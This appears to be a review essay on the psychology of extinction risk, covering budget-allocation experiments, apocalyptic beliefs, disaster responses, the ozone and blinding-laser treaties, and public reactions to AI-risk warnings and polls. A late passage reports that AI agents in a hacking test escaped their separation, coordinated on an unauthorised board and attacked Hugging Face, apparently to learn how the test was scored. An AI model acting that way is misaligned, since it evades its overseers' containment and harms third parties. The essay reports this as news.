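Extinction is a special case in at least one respect, because successes in preventing it do not simply add up. A government that reduces deaths from fires and car crashes can add up the lives saved. But humanity has to survive every extinction risk, so a success against one is worthless if another kills everyone.

Suppose humanity faces two independent dangers, with a 0.9 chance of surviving the first and a 0.5 chance of surviving the second. Its chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Raising the first chance by 0.1 makes this 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.50, while raising the second by 0.1 makes it 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The same improvement does nearly twice as much good against the worse danger, because an improvement against one danger only matters if humanity survives the other, and humanity is much more likely to survive the first than the second.

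*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives a more extreme example. If the chances of surviving two risks are 4% and 40%, raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%).

They also worked out the best way to divide a fixed budget among dangers when every dollar spent on a given danger adds the same amount to the chance of surviving it. Each danger's ratio is the current chance of surviving it divided by the amount the whole budget would add to that chance. Money should go first to the danger with the lowest ratio. Once that ratio has risen to match the next lowest, the two dangers should share the money so that their ratios rise together, and so on until the budget runs out.

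For instance, humanity might face three dangers with survival chances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and have a budget of $100 million that would add 0.2 to any one of them. The best plan is to spend $75 million on the first, $25 million on the second and nothing on the third. This raises the first two chances to 0.45 each and humanity's overall chance of survival from 8.4% to 14.2%. Splitting the money evenly would raise it to only 13.1%.

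Elga and colleagues tested 2,072 Americans on problems like this in two experiments. Participants played the director of an organisation that fights extinction risks and divided an imaginary $100 million between three of those risks. They were told the odds and the effect of spending. They correctly gave more to risks that money could reduce more, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. When the researchers fitted a simple formula to the answers, they found that participants in the first experiment gave the chance of survival only about a quarter of the weight that the best answers required, and the effect of spending about four-fifths.

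Participants in the second experiment read descriptions of the projects as raising the chance of survival instead of lowering the chance of disaster. Some were also told how many times larger the chance of surviving each danger would become if the whole budget went to it. Those numbers are enough to decide which danger to fund first. Neither change helped. The second seems to have confused people, since 59% of that group failed a check question, compared with about a third of the others.

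Participants spread the money evenly, so they weren't simply adding the chances together. If they had been, they should have put it all into whichever danger it could reduce most. Elga and colleagues compare this with earlier findings that people choosing investments tend to put something into every option. They suggest showing decision-makers whole plans, each with its effect on the overall chance of extinction, so that nobody has to compare projects one by one. This sounds sensible, but they did not test it.

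The mistake matters much only if at least one danger is very likely to kill everyone. If the chances of surviving two dangers are 0.95 and 0.99, adding 0.01 to the first makes the chance of surviving both 0.9504, and adding it to the second makes it 0.95, a difference of four in ten thousand. The researchers drew their problems from the whole range between 1% and 99%, so many of the dangers participants considered were far worse than most people believe the real ones are. But someone who thinks AI has an even chance of causing extinction should take the mistake seriously, because every safeguard against the other extinction risks then raises the overall chance of survival by only half as much.

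### People who expect the end

These experiments presented extinction as an event with a probability. Many people also have religious beliefs about the end of the world, and in *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) studied how those beliefs relate to ordinary hazards. In six pilot studies, they developed a questionnaire covering how soon the end will come, whether humans or a divine power will cause it, how much control one has over it and whether it will be good or bad. They then gave it to 1,409 American Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people.

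Nearly a third of respondents said the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers recruited people from particular religious groups, so the share in the whole country may be different. The respondents' answer doesn't conflict with the typical estimate of a 5% chance of extinction, because many believers expect the end of the world to lead to something better.

Each participant also read about one of five kinds of risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (including unregulated AI). They rated how severe it was, how much of its harm they could tolerate and whether they would support extreme measures against it. As examples of such measures, Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, gives devoting a massive part of the national budget to the problem and imposing martial law.

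People who thought the end was near saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures. According to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, the same was true of people who thought humans would cause the end. People who expected a divine power to cause it were less willing to support such measures. The results held after the researchers controlled for political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a tendency to believe conspiracy theories. These are correlations, and someone already frightened of nuclear war may conclude from that fear that the end is near.

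The researchers were puzzled that people who thought the end would be good tolerated more risk but also supported more extreme measures. Billet told DW that people who believe they have a part to play in the apocalypse, and expect a utopia afterwards, can tolerate threats that distress others. That could explain their tolerance of risk, and perhaps their support for extreme measures too, if they see those measures as their part in the apocalypse. Alternatively, answers to a question about martial law may partly reflect a preference for drastic government, whatever the hazard.

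These findings don't support the idea that apocalyptic belief generally makes people passive. If they apply to AI, a warning that humans are about to destroy themselves should fit the beliefs of many religious and nonreligious people, but be less persuasive to those who think God decides the timing. The study had about 280 people for each kind of risk, though, so it is weak evidence about AI in particular.

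### A different mode of thinking?

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known argument that people treat extinction as a special case. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), he accepts that feeling cannot keep up with large numbers, but he also thinks that disasters far larger than any in history, and extinction above all, trigger "a different mode of thinking". He writes that people who would never hurt a child hear about extinction and say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. In his account, they also stop expecting predictions to require expertise, and treat a happy or sad ending as a matter of taste in stories.

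Yudkowsky's explanation is that people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. Human extinction includes the death of one's own children, but people associate the phrase with novels, films and prophecy, so they discuss it calmly, even though they would be horrified to hear that their child had cancer. He admitted that this was only an anecdotal observation and that nobody had yet done experiments on the psychology of existential risk. Later experiments did not set out to test his claim, but they bear on several parts of it.

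Most people still see human deaths as bad when everyone dies. In Coleman and colleagues' three surveys, between 66% and 70% of participants said that extinction within a hundred years would be bad, and only 7% to 9% said it would be good. When asked what they had in mind, most said they were imagining a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused a great deal of suffering, so they seem to have been thinking of the event as well as the phrase. Schubert and colleagues' finding that immediate deaths dominate people's judgments also supports this.

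However, between 21% and 27% said that extinction would be neither good nor bad. It is hard to believe that a quarter of people would say the same about the death of everyone in Britain, one of Yudkowsky's examples, so he may be right about a sizeable minority. Some of them may have reasoned that nobody would be left to suffer from the loss. Religious belief could also produce the calm he noticed. In a PsyPost article, the researcher Lifshin says that in all five of his studies, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios than people who did not. A better test of Yudkowsky's explanation would ask one group about "human extinction" and another about the death of everyone alive, including themselves and their families.

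Billet and colleagues' results partly support Yudkowsky's point about prophecy, since people who expect a divine ending are less willing to pay for prevention. But these are lasting beliefs, and Yudkowsky was describing how people change when the subject turns to extinction. People who expect humans to cause the end also respond to hazards with more concern, though his account suggests they would be detached.

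The allocation experiments also show no sign of a special mode of thinking. Participants divided money between extinction risks much as people divide their savings between funds. This fits the same chapter's more modest remark that people don't become smarter just because the survival of humankind is at stake.

Coleman and colleagues' experiments on priorities offer him the most support. Participants gave a one-in-twenty chance that everyone would die within a century, then ranked preventing it below law and order. Even when they lowered the threshold at which they said it should come first, their priorities did not change. Few people would react so mildly to a one-in-twenty chance that their own child would die, so participants may not have believed their estimate the way they would believe a doctor's. But people also give careless answers to survey questions about unfamiliar probabilities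 of much smaller events. None of these studies compared extinction with a smaller disaster of equal probability, so they cannot show whether the detachment is specific to extinction.

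## Does restraint have to wait for a disaster?

States have accepted limits on ozone-destroying chemicals and on lasers designed to blind people before anyone could point to a victim. Still, people who worry about catastrophic risks often expect governments to act only after a disaster. The three effects seem to support this expectation, because a disaster supplies identified victims and memorable examples that a forecast lacks. Records of donations, insurance and elections show that vivid events do change what people do, but the change is usually brief, and much of the effort goes into rescue rather than prevention.

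### A photograph and a flood

On 2 September 2015, photographs of Alan Kurdi, a drowned Syrian toddler, began to spread on social media, where they reached more than 20 million people. The war in Syria had by then lasted over four years and killed about 250,000 people by a conservative count. Google searches for "Syria" and "refugees" jumped within days, then fell over the following weeks but stayed above their August level.

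Researchers used the records of a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees to measure how long the response lasted. In the week before the photograph appeared, the fund received an average of 34,284 kronor a day, roughly $4,000. The daily average rose to 1,908,437 kronor in the week after, then fell to 404,626 in the second week. By the sixth week it was 57,990 kronor, which was not reliably different from the average before the photograph. The need remained, with 36,000 to 40,000 refugees a month seeking asylum in Sweden.

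Monthly giving was one part of the response that did last. The number of people signing up to give every month rose from 106 in August to 1,061 in September, and hardly any had cancelled by January. (The published share who cancelled, 0.02%, would be a fifth of one person, so it is presumably a misprint for 2%.) These donors decided once, while the photograph was fresh, and their payments then continued whether or not they felt anything.

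This is a before-and-after comparison for one charity in one country, at a time when refugees were in the news every day, so the photograph may not have caused the whole increase. Still, the increase was far larger than anything in the experiments. Even in the early studies with Rokia, her story raised only a little over twice as much as the famine figures. The photograph probably got people to look at a war they had been ignoring, which those letters could not do.

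It also reached politicians. The British prime minister, David Cameron, said that "as a father, I felt deeply moved", according to *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers*. In Canada, where Kurdi's family had hoped to settle, refugees became a major issue in that autumn's election. *(De)constructing Refugee Vulnerability* credits the photograph with the resettlement of some 40,000 Syrians over the next two years. It also cites a survey by Macklin and colleagues in which 83% of Canadians who privately sponsored refugees said that Kurdi's death had influenced them. The survey covered only people who had become sponsors, and people may name a famous photograph when explaining their motives. Canada's response also helped people escape the war without ending it.

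Floods offer a better test, because they strike many places at different times. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked American flood insurance from 1990 to 2007, using floods that the president declared disasters. Ordinary home insurance does not cover floods, so households decide each year whether to buy a separate policy. The federal government sets the price and does not raise it for people whose homes have flooded. In flooded communities, the number of policies per person rose by 8% in the year of the flood and peaked a year later at 9% above its earlier level, then declined until there was no reliable difference after nine years. Even at the peak, most people without insurance still did not buy it.

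One more flood should have given homeowners little new information, because most communities have decades of flood records and public maps of the flood plain. Gallagher assumes that the chance of a flood stayed the same throughout. Less costly floods increased insurance sales as much as costlier ones did. People also responded to floods they had only seen on television. In communities that had stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded place, the number of policies rose by about a third as much as it did in the flooded place, and the rise lasted six years. Living close to the flood made little further difference, and it did not matter whether the two communities had similar histories of flooding.

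This is hard to reconcile with Pachur's conclusion that people discount the news when they estimate how many people die from each cause. Perhaps a flood on the local news seems closer to personal experience than a murder in another state. Or perhaps a reminder makes people worry enough to buy insurance without changing their estimate of the odds.

Forgetting may not fully explain the decline. Insurance fell back faster in communities with growing populations, and the American Economic Association (2016) points out that new residents are not necessarily forgetting, since they never lived through the flood. Gallagher thinks that contracts lasting several years, or renewing automatically, would probably leave homeowners better off by keeping them insured after their alarm fades. This would work much like the monthly donations in Sweden. He also warns that some people may overreact to a flood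 and buy too much cover, in which case a long contract would keep them overinsured.

### Voters pay for rescue

Preventing disasters usually takes public money, and voters seem to give presidents no credit for spending it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004. When relief spending in a county rose, the president's party did better there. An increase from $1 to $10 a person gained the party about 0.8 of a percentage point, and nationally it took about $27,000 of relief to win one vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, won no votes that the researchers could detect.

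The table gives federal spending per person in the three years before each election, in 2008 dollars. It leaves out a programme of grants to fire departments that grew after the September 2001 attacks and was mostly about terrorism.

| Election | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

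Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of preparedness spending prevented about $7 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The $7 figure is imprecise, with a plausible range from under $2 to about $13, though even the low end would repay the spending. It is also an average over the projects the government chose to fund, which were presumably among the better ones.

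The identifiable victim effect fits the details of this pattern badly, even though relief goes to people whom everyone has seen on television, while the people whom a flood wall saves may never know it. Voters rewarded only relief that the government paid directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops. They did not reward collective relief, such as money for clearing debris, although the same disasters had produced the same victims and news reports. So voters may simply have liked receiving money. They might also reward payments to individuals for preparedness, such as a grant for raising a house above flood level, but the estimate for such payments is too imprecise to tell.

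Living through a disaster does not seem to make people more willing to spend on preparing for one. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief. People who had been affected by a disaster did not give reliably more to preparation, whether the researchers used self-reports or local disaster records to identify them. Neither did people who expected a disaster, but more patient people did.

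The researchers also described a dam that would cut flood damage by about $20 million, and varied its cost between $2 million, $8 million and $14 million. People supported it less when it cost more, and information about how well prevention works increased their support. The effects were similar for supporters of both parties and for people with more and less experience of disasters. These are survey answers, so they may not predict votes, but they suggest that a good estimate of costs and benefits might be a better argument for prevention than a reminder of the last disaster.

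### How alarm spreads

A burst of public feeling can still have a lasting effect if it produces a law before it fades. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how this happens. An availability cascade begins when some people express fear of a hazard, perhaps after one dramatic case. Others who know little about the hazard take the talk as evidence and repeat it. The more people talk, the more easily examples come to mind and the likelier the danger seems. Doubters keep quiet because they don't want to look callous, which makes opinion seem more united than it is. Campaigners and journalists find more cases, and eventually officials regulate because it is easier than arguing.

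One of their examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to an old chemical dump. Residents' fears about their health led to evacuations from 1978, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law on cleaning up toxic waste. The law is still in force, long after most Americans stopped thinking about Love Canal. Another is Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 a television report warned that it could give children cancer, and the manufacturer stopped selling it for use on food within months, although nobody had identified a child it had made ill.

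In the Alar case, restraint came without a victim. Parents could easily picture an apple and a sick child, and giving up Alar took almost no sacrifice. So a cascade seems to depend more on a clear picture and a worried audience than on a death.

This process works the same way whether or not the danger is real. Kuran and Sunstein accept that people who campaign this way sometimes do good and sometimes do harm. To limit the harm, they propose insulating civil servants better from public pressure and creating a public database of the scientific evidence on risks. But insulated civil servants would also respond more slowly to justified alarms. The theory is also easier to apply in hindsight than in advance, because many campaigns begin with a frightening case and most presumably fail.

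### Are politicians any different?

The limited evidence suggests that politicians are no less prone to bias than the people who elect them, even though they have staff and expert advice. In experiments in Belgium, Canada and Israel, serving politicians were more inclined than ordinary citizens to stick with whatever option was presented as the status quo and to keep investing in a failing policy. Their willingness to take risks also depended strongly on how the researchers worded the choice. These experiments provide little evidence about whether a photograph of one child moves a minister more than it moves a voter.

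Politicians could also behave as if they were biased because voters reward them for it. Healy and Malhotra found that relief spending rose with the damage a county had suffered, while preparedness spending did not reliably do so. Counties that had voted more heavily for the president's party also received more relief, about 1.8% more for each extra percentage point of the vote. Even a president who knew that flood walls were good value would therefore have an electoral reason to spend on relief.

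Officials of the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave the researchers another explanation for the shift towards relief. After the Loma Prieta earthquake in California in 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, critics had concentrated on the government's failure to help victims. The agency seems to have learned from this to get better at rescue.

Leaders also have to justify their choices, which may push them away from helping distant strangers. In June 2016, 51 American State Department officials signed a memo calling for military force to stop the Syrian government's attacks on civilians. By then the war had killed more than 400,000 people. One hypothesis is that the United States had held back because officials choose whatever is easiest to justify, and protecting national security is easier to justify than saving foreigners, even for people who sincerely value both. This is plausible,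 but the officials who opposed using force could also have been right to fear a conflict with Russia, and that fear needs no psychological explanation.

### The ozone agreement

The Montreal Protocol is strong evidence that restraint does not always require victims. This 1987 treaty limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978 based on this prediction. In March 1985, countries meeting in Vienna agreed to cooperate on research but did not commit to any cuts.

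Two months later, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. NASA turned its satellite measurements into coloured maps with a dark patch over the continent, and people began to call it a hole. In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

The negotiators deliberately left the ozone hole out of their discussions, because nobody had yet shown that CFCs caused it. Scientists announced aircraft measurements linking it to chlorine about two weeks after the signing. The hole probably still got more politicians to pay attention, since a hole is much easier to imagine than a falling concentration of gas, and people already knew and feared skin cancer. It may have influenced the later negotiations more. In 1990 the parties agreed to stop producing CFCs altogether.

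The treaty was meant to save statistical victims, and nobody could have named a person whom ozone loss had killed. The main American justification was a forecast of skin cancers and other harm to Americans, many of them not yet born.

Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, asks why the United States embraced the Montreal Protocol on ozone depletion but rejected the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change. The two problems look similar. Many countries release the gases that cause them, and those gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time. Both problems put future generations at more risk than the present one, and no country can solve either alone. Yet the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously, and George W. Bush cited a 95–0 Senate vote when he opposed Kyoto.

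Sunstein thinks the United States responded differently to the two treaties mainly because of what it expected to gain and lose from each. American estimates put the benefits of the Montreal Protocol so far above the costs that the country would have come out ahead by making the cuts even if nobody else did. For Kyoto, some of the most influential analyses suggested that the United States would lose overall even if every country complied. American companies also led the search for CFC substitutes but fought limits on greenhouse gases.

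Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, note that Britain was much more reluctant than the United States to limit the chemicals that destroy ozone but actively supported limits on greenhouse gases. This is evidence against the idea that the image of the ozone hole drove policy, because British scientists had discovered the hole and the British public could see the same maps as Americans.

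Sunstein's comparison does not show that the image was unimportant, though. He acknowledges in a footnote that the availability heuristic can distort the judgment of governments and citizens, but sets the subject aside to concentrate on material interests. Magraw (2008), the president of an environmental law centre, objects that the two problems differ more than Sunstein allows, because a much wider range of activities causes climate change and dealing with it takes many more measures. He also doubts that anyone can meaningfully apply cost-benefit analysis to it. His first point is good and compatible with Sunstein's explanation. A small number of companies made CFCs, and most people could switch spray cans without noticing a difference, but almost everybody burns fossil fuel.

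The prospect of regulation also helped make CFC substitutes cheap. Producers had shown little interest in substitutes while they expected no new limits. In 1986 the largest producer, DuPont, said it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. People who support restraint only once it is cheap may therefore wait longer than necessary.

### Lasers built to blind

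When governments met in Montreal, scientists could already measure the damage to the ozone layer. But in October 1995, states banned blinding laser weapons before any army had reportedly used them in battle.

Armies had used lasers since the 1960s and 1970s to measure distances and guide bombs, and the beams sometimes injured eyes by accident. By the 1980s, several countries were working on lasers to disable an enemy's sights and sensors, and some of these could also burn a soldier's retina from far away. Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, then held meetings between 1989 and 1991 with laser specialists, eye doctors, psychologists, military officers and lawyers, and published the discussions.

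The laws of war forbid weapons that cause "unnecessary suffering", and lawyers could have argued indefinitely about whether this weapon did. The ICRC made the question more concrete. Eye doctors explained that an invisible, silent beam could instantly destroy a person's useful sight, and that surgeons could not repair the damage. Other experts described how sudden blindness affects adults, including by causing severe depression. The ICRC compared blindness with the wounds that soldiers already suffer and argued that it was worse than most of them.

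One ICRC booklet paired lasers with the gas that blinded soldiers in 1918. Nobody could remember a victim of a laser weapon, but many readers would have seen the old photograph of gassed men queuing with their hands on each other's shoulders, so the ICRC relied on identified victims of a different weapon. Blindness is also easy to imagine, because anyone can close their eyes. The students who tried and failed to picture an inflamed liver thought they were less likely to fall ill. The ICRC avoided that problem by describing an injury people understood instead of the physics of the beam.

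Human Rights Watch and groups representing blinded veterans joined the campaign. At a conference in Vienna in 1995, states added a protocol to a 1980 convention on inhumane weapons. It prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, and it came into force in 1998.

Armies gave up very little. They can still use lasers to find ranges, guide bombs and damage sensors, and the protocol does not cover blindness as a side effect of these uses. The countries with the most pilots and the best optical equipment also had good reason to fear that others would acquire a cheap blinding weapon, and in 1995 a Chinese company was offering one for export. The United States had opposed a ban for years, but it renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently a few weeks before the Vienna conference. The medical evidence probably made the weapon harder to defend, but the officers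 who had to agree also had to consider the danger to their own soldiers' eyes.

The campaign's audience was mainly diplomats, officers and officials, so it did not have to move the public. Most voters had probably never heard of the weapon. Their indifference might have been an obstacle if restraint had required them to pay higher taxes or give up something they liked.

These two agreements refute the claim that restraint always needs victims, but they don't show how often a forecast is enough. People remember them because they succeeded, and nobody has counted the warnings that governments ignored. They also had advantages that agreements on other dangers may lack. Both restricted something narrow that had a substitute or that few people badly wanted. In both cases, experts could demonstrate how the harm would happen without waiting for it, since a chemist can watch chlorine destroy ozone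 in a laboratory and a doctor can examine an eye that a laser has burned.

### Slovic's case for institutions

Slovic has spent much of his career showing how weakly people feel about large numbers of deaths. In the chapter *Psychic Numbing and Mass Atrocity*, Slovic, Zionts and colleagues, several of them lawyers, argue that people's moral intuitions favour individual victims and sensational stories, and that these feelings are hard to sustain. They conclude that "it may only be laws and institutions that can keep us on course". Strong feeling may help to get a law passed, but the law should still apply after the feeling fades.

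Most of their proposals have governments decide in advance. The United Nations Security Council could authorise force for any atrocity above a certain scale, so that its members would have to vote to stop an intervention rather than to start one. Countries could sign a treaty inviting peacekeepers if genocide begins on their soil. National laws could automatically impose sanctions or increase foreign aid once a catastrophe reached a set size, and require more than a simple majority to reverse the decision. The chapter also sketches a scheme in which ten deaths would trigger an investigation and a hundred would give the investigators more powers.

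Slovic and colleagues also want governments to act before the number of deaths is large enough to numb anyone, for example by monitoring countries after a coup or during a civil war. They would give neighbouring states more freedom to intervene, because they think people close to an atrocity are more likely to grasp how serious it is.

The ladder depends on an estimate of the point where concern begins to drop off, and larger experiments mostly contradict the idea that it drops off at all. But the argument for automatic rules still holds if attention fades, as it did in Sweden within six weeks, or if leaders under pressure choose whatever is easiest to justify.

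A more serious difficulty is that governments have rarely invoked the existing law against genocide, the Genocide Convention. Russia had vetoed five Security Council resolutions on Syria by late 2016. A state that doesn't want to intervene is unlikely to sign a treaty that would make it do so. Slovic and colleagues reply that politicians may be more willing to accept reforms that correct errors of judgment than ones that override their interests, and that people who realise they have been numb to a genocide may demand action. That may work where numbing is the main obstacle.

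When conflicting interests are the obstacle, the ozone treaty is a better model because it changed what countries stood to gain. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for the change to substitutes. These measures gave governments a reason to join and comply even if their citizens had never thought about ozone.

A rule based on death counts would also be useless against a disaster that might kill everyone at once. The rule would have to be triggered by warning signs that appear before anyone dies, and governments would have to agree on those signs beforehand. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol requires its members to reassess the scientific evidence at least every four years, and they have tightened its limits several times since 1987.

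## Do warnings of AI catastrophe move the public?

The three effects imply fairly definite predictions about how the public will respond to AI risk. A warning that AI could kill everyone involves no identifiable victim and no event that people remember, so it should change few minds. An incident that people can picture should raise concern for a while, as the photograph of Alan Kurdi did for Syrian refugees. People who tell a pollster that AI worries them should still rank it below the problems they already live with, so the worry should have little effect on their votes.

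In these predictions, "for a while" could mean the six weeks Swedish donations took to fall back or the nine years flood insurance took. The prediction about warnings also assumes that most people start out unconcerned, but polls suggest otherwise. Still, researchers have now run large experiments on warnings, AI agents have carried out a real attack, and pollsters have asked Americans some of the same questions before and after it.

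### Five headlines

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing style would not vary between groups. They ran the experiment in February, May and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons in May.

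The warnings had a small effect. They raised the average rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The June experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the average rose by 0.31, but this increase was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 69 hypotheses across the three experiments.

The word "capable" also makes the answers ambiguous. The researchers asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm, and someone could think AI capable of killing everyone without expecting it to. They noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. But the article does not give the warnings' effect on the perceived ten-year likelihood of a catastrophe, which would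 be the most useful figure for judging whether warnings work.

Regardless of what they had read, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe. They rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, which is surprising if the catastrophe is human extinction. This looks like psychic numbing, but people can't express on a ten-point scale that one outcome is a million times worse than another.

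The headlines about extinction did not consistently reduce people's concern about present harms. In May, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a drop that just missed statistical significance. The larger June experiment found no such drop. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that public debate should not be "either-or". That is reasonable advice for individuals, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that institutions have limited money and time. The study does not show whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

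These experiments probably understate the total effect of warnings. By 2024 participants could have been reading about AI and extinction for a year, because the heads of the main AI companies had signed a public statement on the risk in May 2023. The researchers measured only the added effect of five more headlines. They also asked their questions in the same survey as the headlines, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasted until the next day.

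### Which message would make people act?

People can believe that AI could cause a catastrophe without doing anything about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which messages would make Americans most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (human extinction or something close to it). On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked for the most and least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times.

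Messages about jobs scored highest on average. The three messages about children came next, with similar scores, and messages about existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the results section it ranks fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second to last in some other groups.

Weapons of mass destruction came third. An AI system that helps someone build such a weapon would also cause an AI catastrophe, so the test does not show that people ignore catastrophes in general. They may respond better to one involving a weapon they already know about, which would fit the evidence that a danger seems more likely when it is easy to imagine. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that news about global security at the time helped raise the score.

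The method forces people to choose, so they can't call every message very persuasive. But it only ranks the messages against each other. The lowest-ranked message might still persuade many people, and the highest-ranked might persuade hardly anyone to act. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. The average for mental health was low largely because of one message, about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt what was real. People picked the other two as most compelling about as often as least compelling. One or two weak messages could have lowered the average for existential risk in the same way.

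People were also predicting their own behaviour, and the test didn't give them a chance to act, such as a petition to sign. The paper's focus groups give a reason to doubt the predictions. People cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. So the theme that won the test may lead people to retrain rather than write to Congress.

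The authors work for advocacy and campaign groups: the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They say they want to mobilise the public. Their result supports the strategy they recommend, which is to campaign on jobs and children and use the pressure this creates to win broader safety rules. But they also take the risk of extinction seriously and say that early warnings of it moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to do badly.

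Their explanation is weaker than their result. They argue that people recoil from reminders of death, underestimate accelerating growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The claim about death relies on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded that they will die defend themselves by clinging to their existing beliefs and dismissing the reminder. Psychologists dispute the research behind this theory, and Trippenbach and colleagues admit that applying it to AI is "inferential", with no direct experiment to support it.

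The paper's own evidence also fits poorly with the idea that fear of death is an obstacle. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about runaway AI, though they must remind people of death at least as much. In a footnote, the paper accepts that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, changed public opinion, and explains that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. If that is right, people lack familiar examples of AI catastrophe, and fear of death is not much of an obstacle.

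### A real attack and a round of warnings

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that the agents were probably its own, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board during a test of their hacking skills, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

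In some ways this is the vivid example that AI had lacked. Agents slipped out of a test, organised themselves and attacked a real company, and neither company knew at first. But the attack killed nobody, and there was no identified victim whose photograph a newspaper could print. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, a motive much harder to picture than a burglar's. The attack is therefore a rather weak test of whether vivid events raise concern, because if concern rose very little, a supporter of the availability heuristic could reply that the attack was not vivid enough.

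In September, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned and warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, called for slower development, as did Elon Musk. Donald Trump dismissed the warnings as a "hoax".

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed AI companies' calls for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Slowing down would be a good thing according to 55% of respondents, while 13% thought it would be a bad thing.

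Over the next few weeks, several pollsters asked whether AI might destroy humanity, and their results look very different until one reads the questions.

| Pollster and dates in 2026 | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity | 63% |
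| Reuters/Ipsos, six days to 5 October | AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind (registered voters) | 62% |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |

In the Politico poll, 17% called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it "moderate", according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The two strongest answers add up to 37%, close to the 33% who see a "high risk" in the ABC poll. As with the students' estimates of yearly deaths, the absolute figures depend on how the question is worded.

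The 17% is hard to take literally. But nearly a third of the Americans in the study of apocalyptic beliefs expected the world to end in their lifetime, so a fair number of people may answer any question about the end of the world with near certainty. In Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), the share was 17% among both Trump voters and Harris voters, although 58% of Harris voters favoured a pause in development, compared with 44% of Trump voters.

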